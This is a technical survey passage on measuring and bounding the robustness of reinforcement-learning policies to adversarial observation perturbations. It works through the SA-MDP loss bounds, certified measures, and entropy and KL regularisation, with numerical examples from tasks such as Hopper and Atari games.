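A policy can have a small relative loss and still perform poorly. One set of Ant policies that Li and colleagues trained against an adversary lost under 4%, but their natural return was only 1,709. Relative loss also depends on where the reward's zero point lies. Hopper gives a bonus for staying upright, so a policy that earns 3,000 naturally but stands still when its observations are perturbed has lost 67%. Without that bonus, the same behaviour would count as a loss of 100%. Tables should give both the natural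 and the perturbed return, so that readers can calculate the loss.

### Certified measures

Attacks can show that a policy is fragile but can't prove it safe. Certified measures instead compute bounds on what the network can output for any observation within the budget.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 3y, and the budget allows x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. The unit's output then lies between 0 and 1. The next layer takes these intervals as its inputs, and so on to the actions. The resulting limits are valid but often too wide, because the method allows every unit to take its worst value at once, even when no single observation could cause that.

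For games with a few separate actions, the action certification rate is the share of actions during play that are proved to stay the same under every perturbation within the budget. An uncertified action isn't necessarily fragile. One of the Pong agents that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2020 had a rate of zero but kept a perfect score of 21 under a gradient-based attack. The measure doesn't apply directly to Hopper, where almost any change in the observation changes the torques slightly. The equivalent for Hopper is a proved limit on how far each torque can move.

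A high rate of certified actions doesn't guarantee a high return either. If 99% of the actions in a 1,000-step episode are certified, an attacker may still be able to change the other ten. The rate weights all steps equally, but one wrong action early on can put the agent on a completely different course.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, therefore proposed a score based on reward, greedy worst-case reward. At each step the program computes lower and upper limits for the probability of every action. An action counts as possible if its upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. The program then takes the possible action that the policy normally rates lowest, and adds up the rewards over the episode. For example:

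| Action | Normal probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Stay | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Down | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | No |

Here the program takes "stay". The computing time grows linearly with episode length, but the result is an estimate, because the lowest-rated action may not lead to the lowest return. An exhaustive version, absolute worst-case reward, follows every possible action at every step. In a game without chance events, no attack within the budget can push the return below this result. But two possible actions at each of 80 steps can produce up to about 10²⁴ sequences, and Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures only on the first 80 steps of the game Freeway.

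In these results, the share of certified actions is only loosely connected to reward. An agent for the game RoadRunner had 60% of its actions certified and a greedy worst-case reward of zero, while a Pong agent with 76% certified kept the full score of 21. The RoadRunner agent still scored 44,300 under a gradient-based attack with the same budget. Either that attack failed to find a serious weakness or the computed limits were too wide, and the two RoadRunner scores aren't enough to tell which.

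### Variation between runs and between attackers

The ± figures in tables of returns often describe only the variation between episodes. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 figure for plain PPO on Hopper, 3,168 ± 542, covers 50 episodes of one trained policy, so it is little guide to the result of a second training run. They therefore trained at least 15 policies per task with plain PPO and as many with their penalty, attacked them all, and compared the medians and quartiles. The median is roughly the return to expect from a single training run. For a related algorithm, DDPG, they tabulated the policy with the median attacked return out of 11 runs.

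Andam and colleagues instead searched over training settings, kept the policies with high natural returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 robust Sarsa attackers, ran the full test on the rest and reported the best. Their scores show what a method can reach after a careful search, so they should tend to be higher than a median run's.

Robustness is also scored by the interquartile mean, which averages the episode returns left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. This reduces the influence of rare, extreme episodes, but it can hide regular failures, which matter most for a safety claim. If a robot scores 4,800 in 80% of episodes and 300 in the other 20%, the ordinary mean is 3,900 and the interquartile mean is 4,800.

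The learned attacks are sensitive to their settings, and a badly tuned attacker makes a policy look robust. Andam and colleagues therefore tested each method on each task against 2,328 attackers: 1,296 trained with PA-AD (432 combinations of settings), 600 with SA-RL (200 combinations) and 432 with robust Sarsa (144 combinations). They used three random seeds for each combination. The PA-AD learning rates, for example, ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01. Earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

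Each attacker played 1,000 episodes. That many are needed partly because the lowest of 2,328 averages is likely to be somewhat low by chance. If returns have a standard deviation of 500, a single average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 16, so chance should account for only a small part of a large drop.

One such sweep took about 1,382 CPU-hours, of which PA-AD used 935, SA-RL 275 and robust Sarsa 172. Across eight methods and three tasks, the total was about 33,000 CPU-hours, or nearly four years on a single CPU, excluding the tests used to select the policies. Training one policy took between two and just over three hours. Few research groups will devote so much more computing time to testing a policy than to training it, and the designers of a defence have little incentive to strengthen the attackers. Plain PPO was not among the eight methods, so its robustness figures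 come from smaller tests and may still be too high.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

An attacked return may be low because the policy reacts badly to a false observation that a better policy would have handled, or because the attack removed information that any policy would need. The worst attacked return doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can corrupt most of the observation and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same corruption makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. A robust policy should take another route if there is one, but otherwise the agent learns nothing from a full-strength attack.

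Their attacks adapt to the situation. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for a given state and action, the best policy adapted to that attack can still reach a return of at least

worst-case return + α × (undisturbed return − worst-case return)

The formula uses the return of the best policy for undisturbed conditions and the return of the best policy for the worst case. If the undisturbed return is 300, the worst-case return is 100 and α is 0.3, the attack must still allow a policy to achieve a return of 160. The attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation separately from its size, and reduces the size in critical situations. A learned critic estimates the return for each size, so the guarantee is only approximate with neural networks.

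In their theory, Li and colleagues restrict the adversary to false observations that leave the best action unchanged, but their experiments, like most others, use the ordinary budget ε.

Schott and colleagues designed their attacks mainly for training. Used as a test, an attack that leaves the task solvable would help to show whether the policy or the task caused a failure. But it would understate the danger from a real adversary, who has no reason to keep the task solvable.

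## How much return a perturbed observation can cost

An attack may fail to lower a policy's return because the attack is poor, but a proved limit on the lost return would hold against every attacker within the budget. To prove such a limit, Zhang and colleagues first had to define exactly what the attacker may do, which they did in a model called a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

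### A decision process with an adversary

An ordinary decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities p, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The SA-MDP adds a set B(s) for each state s, containing the observations the adversary may show the policy in place of s. In the MuJoCo experiments, B(s) contains every observation within ε of s in each coordinate. The adversary ν picks ν(s) from this set. The policy draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the environment transitions from the true state s.

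The adversary chooses observations based on the policy it is attacking. The standard model of noisy sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, doesn't cover this case because it fixes the probability of each observation in advance.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary always gives the same false observation in the same state. This assumption does not weaken the adversary against a policy without memory, because the adversary then faces an ordinary decision process, as with SA-RL. In such a process, some fixed rule always does at least as well as any rule that uses memory or chance, and a single adversary is the strongest from every starting state.

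Let Ṽ(s) be the policy's expected discounted return from s under that strongest adversary. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

Ṽ(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)

Here the policy draws the action a from π(· | ŝ), but the next state s′ depends on s and a, so the false observation ŝ affects only the choice of action.

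To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for Ṽ, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the results as its new guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D in any state. For a given ŝ, the rewards cancel when the two results are subtracted, so the results differ by at most γD. Taking the minimum over ŝ can't increase that bound. The update is therefore a contraction, which means that the equation has exactly one solution and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 falls below 1 within 459 rounds.

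This procedure gives the exact worst case for a fixed policy, as long as the program can list the states. Dividing each of Hopper's 11 readings into ten levels would produce 100 billion states, so researchers test Hopper policies with attacks instead.

### Three states and two actions

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the SA-MDP with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The policy earns 1 for moving out of S1, for staying in S2 and for staying in S3, and otherwise nothing. The adversary may report any state as any other. (The transitions printed in their appendix for S2 and S3 conflict with the rewards. The version here reproduces their values.)

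Without an adversary, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in the other two states. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. The adversary can reduce the return to 0 from every state by reporting S1 as S2, so that the policy stays, and S2 and S3 as S1, so that it moves. Iterating the Bellman equation under this attack from an initial value of 100 gives 99 in all three states after the first round and 98.01 after the second, and the values converge to 0.

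A policy that tosses a fair coin in every state earns a reward half the time, for a value of 50. The adversary can't lower this, because the policy's actions don't depend on its observations.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best ordinary policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
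| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

The last two rows are not in the original example but follow from the same equation. In the last five rows the policy ignores its observation, so an attack does not change the values.

In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but the example shows that this need not be true in an SA-MDP. Six of the eight deterministic policies stay on at least one observation and move on at least one other, so the adversary can always prompt the action that earns nothing. The other two, "always move" and "always stay", each fail to match the coin toss in at least one of the three states. The adversary can choose false observations to exploit a deterministic policy's fixed responses, but it can't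 predict a coin toss.

A policy that picks its actions by coin toss is safe from perturbed observations only because it ignores the observation, so it is weak evidence that a Hopper controller should keep the randomness in its actions after training.

The example also shows that there may be no policy that is best in every state. Such a policy would have to match "always stay" from S2 and S3 by earning 1 at every step. Since the adversary can report either state as S1, the policy would have to stay when it observes S1 too. It would then always stay and earn nothing from S1, where the coin toss earns 50. In the table, raising the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 19 points to the return from S2 but takes 18 from the return from S1.

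This result matters less in practice than it might seem. A policy with the highest average return under attack does exist when the mix of starting states is fixed and the number of states and actions is finite. PPO also maximises average return over starting states, and Hopper always starts in nearly the same upright pose. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the definition of optimality or allowing policies with memory.

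### Bounding the loss

Even without a best policy, a limit on the loss of a given policy is possible. Let M be the largest absolute reward, and let d be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at a true state s and at an allowed false observation ŝ, over all states. Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues gives, for every state,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2M × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × d

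The proof treats the policy and its adversary together as a second policy, π′, which receives the true state s but acts as π would on seeing ν(s). The loss is then the difference in return between two ordinary policies. Joshua Achiam and colleagues had already bounded such differences in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) to find how far an update can safely change a policy. Their bound contains a freely chosen function, which Zhang and colleagues set to zero, leaving two parts.

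In the states that π normally visits, π′ may choose different actions and so earn different rewards. If the two policies are a distance d apart, the expected reward at one step differs by at most 2Md. The discounted weights of all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so this part of the difference in return is at most 2Md/(1 − γ).

Different actions also lead to different states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the average distance between the two policies' actions to bound how much the states they visit can differ. The resulting loss is at most 2γMd/(1 − γ)².

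Zhang and colleagues omitted the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the first part, as Andam and colleagues point out in their preprint of September 2026. With the factor restored, the two parts add up neatly:

2M/(1 − γ) + 2γM/(1 − γ)² = 2M/(1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the two parts of the corrected constant are 200 and 19,800, which sum to 20,000. The original constant is 2 + 19,800 = 19,802.

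The two bounds differ by only 1%, but the original can fail. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step while it takes a safe action, and a single wrong action makes it earn −1 at that step and every later step. With true observations, it always takes the safe action. With the worst false observation, it takes the wrong action with probability 1 in 20,000 at each step, so d = 0.00005. Its value falls from 100 to 99.005, a loss of 0.995, which exceeds the original bound of 0.990 but not the corrected bound of 1.

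Andam and colleagues also replace the largest distance over all states with an average over the states that the unperturbed policy visits, giving more weight to earlier visits. This step is sound because the 2017 theorem already contains that average. The average can leave out states reached only under attack because the second part of the bound already accounts for the worst case of where a changed action leads.

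Using the average instead of the maximum can greatly lower the limit on the loss. Suppose false observations change the action distribution by 0.5 in states that make up a thousandth of the weighted visits, and nowhere else. The version with the maximum allows a loss of about 9,900, while the version with the average allows 10. A program can also estimate the average from recorded steps, whereas the maximum over all states cannot be determined from a sample. However, the version with the average limits only the loss averaged over starting states, not the loss from the worst one.

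### Reading the bound in numbers

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every discounted return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The corrected bound is below 200 only if the distance is below 0.01. For other discount factors the threshold is 1 − γ, so the distance must be smaller when the planning horizon is longer.

The threshold has a simple meaning. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to a 1% chance per step that the false observation changes the action. At γ = 0.99, the policy in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, so about one action in that span will differ. The bound has to allow for the possibility that this one action ruins everything after it, as it does in the trap example:

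| Distance d | Loss in the trap example | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 168 | 1,000 |
| 0.197 | 192 | 3,940 |

The distance in the last row comes from the earlier foot torque example. The change in torque there is fairly ordinary, and the bound for it is about 20 times the largest possible loss. To reduce the distance to 0.01, the mean torque could move by no more than 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, it could move by no more than 0.00025.

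A better proof would not help much if it used only the distance d, because the policy in the trap example does lose 168 of a possible 200 points when d is 0.05. A useful guarantee for Hopper would need to account for how much each action affects the return, since one poor torque rarely decides a whole episode. Some of the other bounds that Andam and colleagues derive include advantages for this purpose.

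Part of the looseness is easier to remove, by shifting every reward by a constant. If rewards lie between 0 and 3, then M = 3. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward, including the zero reward after an episode has ended, halves M without changing any policy's loss.

When a robot trained with PPO applies only the mean torque, the distance is 1 in every state where a false observation changes that torque, however slightly. If a false observation can change the torque in every state, the bound is 20,000, so it guarantees nothing for the controller that runs on the robot.

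The other problem is the size of the term that Andam and colleagues add to account for PPO's slightly outdated data. This term is 2 × 20,000 times the average distance between the old and new policies. Schulman and colleagues report a KL divergence of about 0.02 for the first update on Hopper, which allows a distance of up to 0.1, so the term could reach 4,000 even if false observations had no effect.

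The theorem is therefore much more useful as a reason to add a penalty than as a guarantee of safety. Training can reduce the distance in the theorem, and when that distance is zero, no return is lost, as with the coin toss. Zhang and colleagues built their smoothness penalty on this distance, though they dropped the constant and chose the penalty's weight by trial. Only experiments can show whether reducing the distance to, say, 0.05 protects a robot.

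### When the best action never changes

In the three-state example, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 in every state when there is no attack, but no policy that withstands the adversary comes close to that in all three. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that such conflicts between robustness and return are rare in realistic tasks.

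Let Q* be the action value under the best ordinary policy. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state as

B*(s) = all ŝ in B(s) for which the action with the highest Q* is the same as at s

Their consistency assumption is that B*(s) = B(s) for every state, so no allowed false observation changes the best action. Under this assumption, they prove that a deterministic optimal robust policy exists and that it is also the best policy without an attack. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build the restriction into the decision process by defining an intrinsic SA-MDP, where the adversary may choose only from B*(s). They conclude that making a policy more robust need not lower its natural return.

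This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. A policy that takes the best action for whatever state it observes will, by assumption, take the right action under every allowed false observation. Its return under attack therefore equals its natural return, which is the highest any policy can achieve. In the three-state example, the restriction forbids the adversary from reporting S1 as S2 or S3, or either of those as S1. Those false reports caused the loss in return, and without them the best ordinary policy keeps its value of 100.

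The substantial claim is therefore that real tasks nearly satisfy the assumption. This is plausible for Atari games. Changing the brightness of some pixels by 1/255 doesn't move the ball in Pong, so the right action stays the same. Hopper is different because a false reading of its 11 numbers usually describes another possible state. For example, the sensor might report a lean of 0.08 radians when the robot is leaning by 0.05, and the two leans might need different torques.

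Both papers also assume a finite set of actions, while Hopper's torques are continuous. If the best torque rises smoothly with the lean, even a tiny error in the reported lean changes the best torque slightly. Taken literally, the definition would then exclude almost every false observation that is relevant to the torque, so the policy would have very little protection under the theorem.

With finitely many actions, the assumption fails in states close to a boundary where the best action switches. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues prove that these states lie within ε of states where two actions tie for best or where Q* is discontinuous. They estimate the size of this set as roughly εⁿ, where n is the number of coordinates. For Hopper, with a budget of ε = 0.075 and n = 11, that would be about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

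This estimate applies when ties occur at isolated points, but ties usually form a surface. If Q* is continuous and two neighbouring regions have different best actions, those actions must tie all along the border. The share of states within ε of such a surface is proportional to ε, regardless of the number of coordinates. Suppose the best action switches when a single normally distributed reading crosses its mean. About 6% of states are then within 0.075 standard deviations of the switch, or about 60 steps in a 1,000-step episode.

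These exceptions may still have little effect on return. Close to a smooth boundary, the two actions have almost the same value, so a wrong choice loses little at any one step. The loss is large where the values change sharply, for instance where one more step in the wrong direction makes a fall unavoidable. The theorem on the size of the exceptional set can't be used to tell these cases apart, and an adversary would look for the ones with large losses.

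Trained policies can be fragile even if the best policy is robust. Ordinary PPO pursues that best policy, yet the undefended Hopper policies that Li and colleagues tested in December 2025 collapsed under the strongest attack. The 2024 paper attributes this fragility to how training measures error. Its theorem constructs a decision process in which a learned Q can be very close to Q* on average and lead to bad choices in only a tiny share of states, while almost every state still has one of those bad states within the perturbation budget.

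Suppose, for example, that the learned policy observes a single reading between 0 and 1 and errs only in seven evenly spaced bands, each 0.0001 wide. Without an attack it would rarely go wrong, since the bands cover 0.07% of the range. But with a budget of 0.075, every state is close enough to a band for the adversary to report a value inside it. If the error of Q is instead small at every point, the theorem limits the vulnerable states in this process to a share of about 2ε, those next to the true boundary.

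## Entropy bonuses, KL penalties, weight decay and dropout

Engineers add several regularisers to training for reasons unrelated to observation attacks. An entropy bonus keeps a policy trying varied actions, and a KL penalty can hold it close to behaviour that already works. Weight decay and dropout come from supervised learning, where they limit overfitting. Proofs of robustness exist for the entropy and KL terms, but they cover changed rewards and, to a lesser extent, changed dynamics.

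### Three uses of KL divergence

Three penalties use KL divergence, and each compares a different pair of distributions. PPO's own KL penalty compares the policy before and after an update. A reference penalty compares the policy with a fixed policy, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty compares the same policy's action distributions at the true observation and at a perturbed one.

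Suppose a jumpy policy has a mean foot torque of 0.3 at the true observation and −0.3 at a false one nearby. A steady policy has a mean of 0.3 at both. The reference policy always has a mean of 0, and all three policies have a spread of 0.5.

| KL divergence between | Jumpy policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before and after an update that changes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The policy and the reference, at either observation | 0.18 | 0.18 |
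| The policy at the true and at the false observation | 0.72 | 0 |

An attacker can exploit the jumpy policy but not the steady one, and only the smoothness penalty distinguishes them.

For a finite set of n actions, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with the uniform policy as its reference. The KL divergence from a policy to the uniform policy equals ln n minus the policy's entropy, so maximising the entropy minimises the divergence.

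The entropy bonus has less effect on Hopper's Gaussian policy. The entropy of a Gaussian is ½ ln(2πeσ²) per joint, which depends on the spread σ but not on the mean. When σ is a free parameter, the bonus therefore gives no gradient to the network that computes the means. It can still affect the means indirectly, because a wider spread changes which actions the robot tries during training. But a controller that applies only the mean torque gets no direct benefit from the bonus.

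### A guarantee against changed rewards

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy at every step to the reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that an agent trained this way also maximises its worst-case return over a set of changed reward functions. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a similar result for any objective that is concave in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives exactly which reward changes a KL penalty protects against.

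For example, an agent chooses once between two actions, with rewards 1 and 0. It maximises its expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence of its policy from a uniform policy. Here the penalty weight λ, which papers on entropy call the temperature, is 0.5. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). This is e², or about 7.39, for the better action and 1 for the worse one, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

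Now let an adversary lower the reward of each action a by Δ(a), or raise it if Δ(a) is negative, as long as

sum over actions of u(a) × exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1

where u is the uniform policy. With Δ = 0 for both actions the sum is exactly 1, so the adversary can cut one reward only by raising the other. Against a policy π, the most harmful allowed change is

Δ(a) = λ ln(π(a)/u(a))

In the example, this takes 0.28 from the better action's reward and adds 0.72 to the worse action's, so the agent earns about 0.72 whichever it chooses. The penalised objective has the same value, since 0.88 minus 0.5 times the divergence of 0.33 is also 0.72.

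Other policies do worse against the same set of reward changes:

| Probability of the better action | Expected reward, unchanged | Worst case over allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary can cut that action's reward by up to 0.35. The compensating rise in the other action's reward does not help the agent, because the agent never takes that action.

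A larger λ covers larger changes in reward but lowers the guaranteed reward. The adversary can reduce either reward by at most λ ln 2, which is 0.07 at λ = 0.1, 0.35 at λ = 0.5 and 1.39 at λ = 2. The guaranteed reward under the best policy is 0.93, 0.72 and 0.56 at these three values.

In longer tasks, the adversary changes the rewards in every state under the same constraint. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that, for the best penalised policy, the worst-case cut to an action's reward equals that action's advantage under the penalised value function. They trained agents in a small grid world that gave +5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping into water. In a cell beside the goal, the worst-case adversary lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the rewards for moving towards the water. The guarantee holds for any stochastic policy, but a poorly trained one has a low penalised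 objective and so a low guaranteed return.

Husain and colleagues add that the trained policy is also optimal for the worst-case reward. This is true but uninformative in the one-step example, because the two worst-case rewards are equal, so every policy is optimal.

Eysenbach and Levine stated their theorem in terms of entropy without a reference policy, and this leads to odd conclusions. In the one-step example, omitting the reference policy raises both worst-case rewards by 0.35, to 1.06, which is more than the agent could earn with no adversary. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that in this version the worst-case change never lowers a reward, and that the unchanged reward lies outside the allowed set. Eysenbach and Levine had also argued that stronger regularisation might make a policy less robust. Using the uniform policy as the reference removes these problems without changing the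 trained policy.

### Changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine extend their result to changed dynamics by treating a change in dynamics as a change in reward. A heavier leg, for instance, makes some paths through the task more likely and others less so. If they weight each path's return by how much its probability changed and then take logarithms, the weights become terms added to the reward, and the theorem about rewards applies.

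This gives only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the agent must train on a different reward:

(1/T) × ln r + entropy of the next state

where T is the number of steps and r, the original reward, must be positive. The entropy of the next state depends on the simulator's randomness and can be hard to compute, although it drops out if that randomness is the same everywhere. The factor 1/T has a larger effect. Suppose an agent chooses 1,000 times between rewards of 3 and 1, and policy entropy has a weight of 1, as in their analysis. The agent would then pick the better action with probability 0.5003. Taken literally, the recipe produces almost random behaviour in long tasks.

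Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than this suggests. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the hole displacement that most harmed each trained agent. With small displacements, a standard agent and a maximum-entropy agent both succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did. In a pushing task, they moved the puck after 20 steps, and only the agent trained with the largest entropy weight coped with large shifts. The pushing task is better evidence for entropy itself, because it compared different weights within one method. They stress that the benefit appears only at relatively large weights.

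Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no regularisation term that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can exactly account for the return lost to changed dynamics. Their proof uses a reward of 1 at every step. Changing the dynamics then does not alter the return, so the term would have to be zero, but a constant reward does not make entropy zero.

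They also show that, for any entropy weight, one can construct tasks in which the regularised policy's average return over its worst episodes is lower than the unregularised policy's by an arbitrarily large amount. The entropy term does not favour paths with predictable returns, so it can lead an agent to choose a riskier one.

### Spreading out over states

Policy entropy makes the agent vary its actions in each state, which protects against an adversary that exploits its choice of action there. The agent may still follow roughly one path, however. State entropy measures how widely the agent spreads its visits over different states. Ashlag and colleagues show that adding state entropy to the objective also gives an exact guarantee against changed rewards, but for a different set of allowed changes. It protects against an adversary that exploits which states the agent visits most.

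The weight on state entropy determines how far the adversary can concentrate its reward changes in a few states. Suppose there are ten states and the adversary has an allowance of 0.1. As the weight approaches zero, the adversary can cut the reward in any state by at most 0.1. As the weight grows large, only the average cut over the ten states must be at most 0.1, so the adversary could take 1.0 from one state and nothing from the other nine.

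Under changed dynamics, they again obtain only a lower bound. It uses the average logarithm of the reward, which makes it loose even when the dynamics have not changed. For example, an agent that spends half its time in each of two states, with rewards of 3 and 1, earns 2 per step on average, but the bound guarantees at most 1.73, the geometric mean. Adding policy entropy weakens the bound, although it often helped in their experiments.

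One of these experiments used PPO to train a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal, then tested it with a wall in the way. For each kind of entropy, Ashlag and colleagues used the largest weight that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5%. They trained with 25 random seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes. Policies trained with state entropy, plus some policy entropy to stabilise training, reached the goal substantially more often than those trained with policy entropy alone. In a grid world, with a different algorithm, state entropy also did better against a large wall, but policy entropy did slightly better against small scattered obstacles.

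State entropy is harder to estimate than policy entropy. The error of the usual estimator shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of recorded episodes and D the number of coordinates. For Hopper, which has 11 coordinates, halving the error would take 2,048 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for policy entropy. Researchers can reduce D by measuring entropy over a few coordinates. With only four episodes per estimate in the pushing task, Ashlag and colleagues could no longer clearly distinguish the results of state entropy from those of policy entropy when the wall was present. Performance without the wall hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

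In all of these tests the disturbance was in the task itself, and the agent's observations were correct.

### From changed rewards to false observations

A small extension of the one-step example shows that a false observation can do more harm than any allowed change of reward, so the reward guarantee does not carry over to observation attacks.

Suppose a task has two states, A and B. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. In B, the rewards are reversed. With λ = 0.5, the policy takes the better action with probability 0.88 in each state. If an attacker makes A look like B, the policy goes right with probability 0.88, and its expected reward is 0.12, below the 0.72 guaranteed under the reward changes that the constraint allows. The attack has the same effect as swapping the two rewards in A, which lowers one by 1 and raises the other by 1. The constraint does not allow this swap,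 because the sum in the constraint would be 3.8, above the limit of 1.

The constraint on reward changes depends only on λ and the reference policy. The effect of a false observation depends on how differently the network responds to the true and false observations, and an entropy or reference penalty is not based on that difference.

Such a penalty can still help by making the policy less decisive everywhere:

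| Penalty weight λ | Reward with true observations | Reward when A looks like B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Here, any improvement in performance under attack reduces performance without an attack by the same amount. As λ grows, the policy approaches the coin-toss policy, which false observations cannot affect because it ignores its observations.

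A very strong KL penalty towards a fixed reference distribution would make the general bound on lost return informative. If the KL divergence from the reference is at most k at every observation, Pinsker's inequality keeps each action distribution within √(k/2) of the reference in total variation distance, so any two of the policy's action distributions are at most √(2k) apart. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if √(2k) is below 0.01, so k must be below 0.00005. A policy with two actions and a uniform reference would then have to keep both probabilities between 0.495 and 0.505, so it could barely respond to its observations.

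The argument about constant rewards also applies to observations. If every step earns the same reward, no false observation can lower the return, so no term that ignores the reward can equal the return lost to an attack. The smoothness penalty also ignores the reward, so it can at best bound the lost return.

Smoothness does at least appear in the bounds on harm, and entropy does not. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study agents that must keep a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. They assume that moving the observation by a distance ε changes the action distribution by at most Lε in total variation distance. One false observation then raises the expected discounted cost by at most

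2Lε × C × (p + γ/(1 − γ))

where C is the largest cost of one step and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and Lε = 0.01, the bound is 2.00 right beside a hazard and 1.98 well away from one. Liu and colleagues take the term p as a reason to stay away from danger, but with this discount factor it has little influence on the bound.

They also describe an attack that raises the reward. A vehicle rewarded for arriving sooner might respond to false observations by driving faster and hitting something. The entropy theorems provide a guarantee on return, which would not rule this out.

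Entropy may help more directly with avoiding danger. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, consider agents that must never enter certain failure states. A safe policy can have an entropy of up to ln 4, or 1.39, in a state with four safe moves, but its entropy must be zero in a state with only one. An agent rewarded for accumulating entropy over time therefore prefers routes with many safe moves. In a grid world with a cliff, the agent's most likely path moved further from the edge as the entropy weight rose, but took longer to reach the target. Such policies also withstood stronger action noise than was present in training.

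Since a false observation also causes harm through wrong actions, extra distance from a cliff should help against occasional observation errors. It would help less against an attacker who can push the agent towards the edge at every step. PPO's ordinary entropy bonus may not make the agent keep this distance at all. It rewards entropy only in the states already recorded and leaves entropy out of the advantage, so the agent gets no credit for reaching a state with more options later.

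### PPO with noisy observations

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested how PPO's entropy coefficient affects robustness to noisy observations. They trained policies to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations (a three-variable model of convection) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (a model of unstable flame fronts, among other things). For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five entropy coefficients, including zero. Training was noise-free and lasted one million steps for Lorenz and two million for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky.

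The entropy coefficient fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, whatever its starting value. For the remaining three quarters, all the policies were trained on the same objective, with no entropy bonus. Any difference in robustness at the end must therefore come from the early bonus's lasting effect on the policy.

They then added Gaussian noise to the observations at three strengths and measured the relative increase in cost:

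(cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise

If noise raises the cost from 100 to 130, for example, this measure is 0.3. On both systems, policies trained with a moderate initial coefficient degraded less under noise than those trained with none. As the coefficient rose further, robustness kept improving on Lorenz but worsened again on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, most clearly at the largest coefficient. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues show these results as box plots without tabulating averages, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its precise size.

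With ten policies per setting, the improvement is unlikely to come from a single lucky run. But the reversal means that a coefficient that helps on one system may be too large for another, and the theory does not predict the turning point. As with relative loss, a policy can score well on this measure even if it performs poorly without noise.

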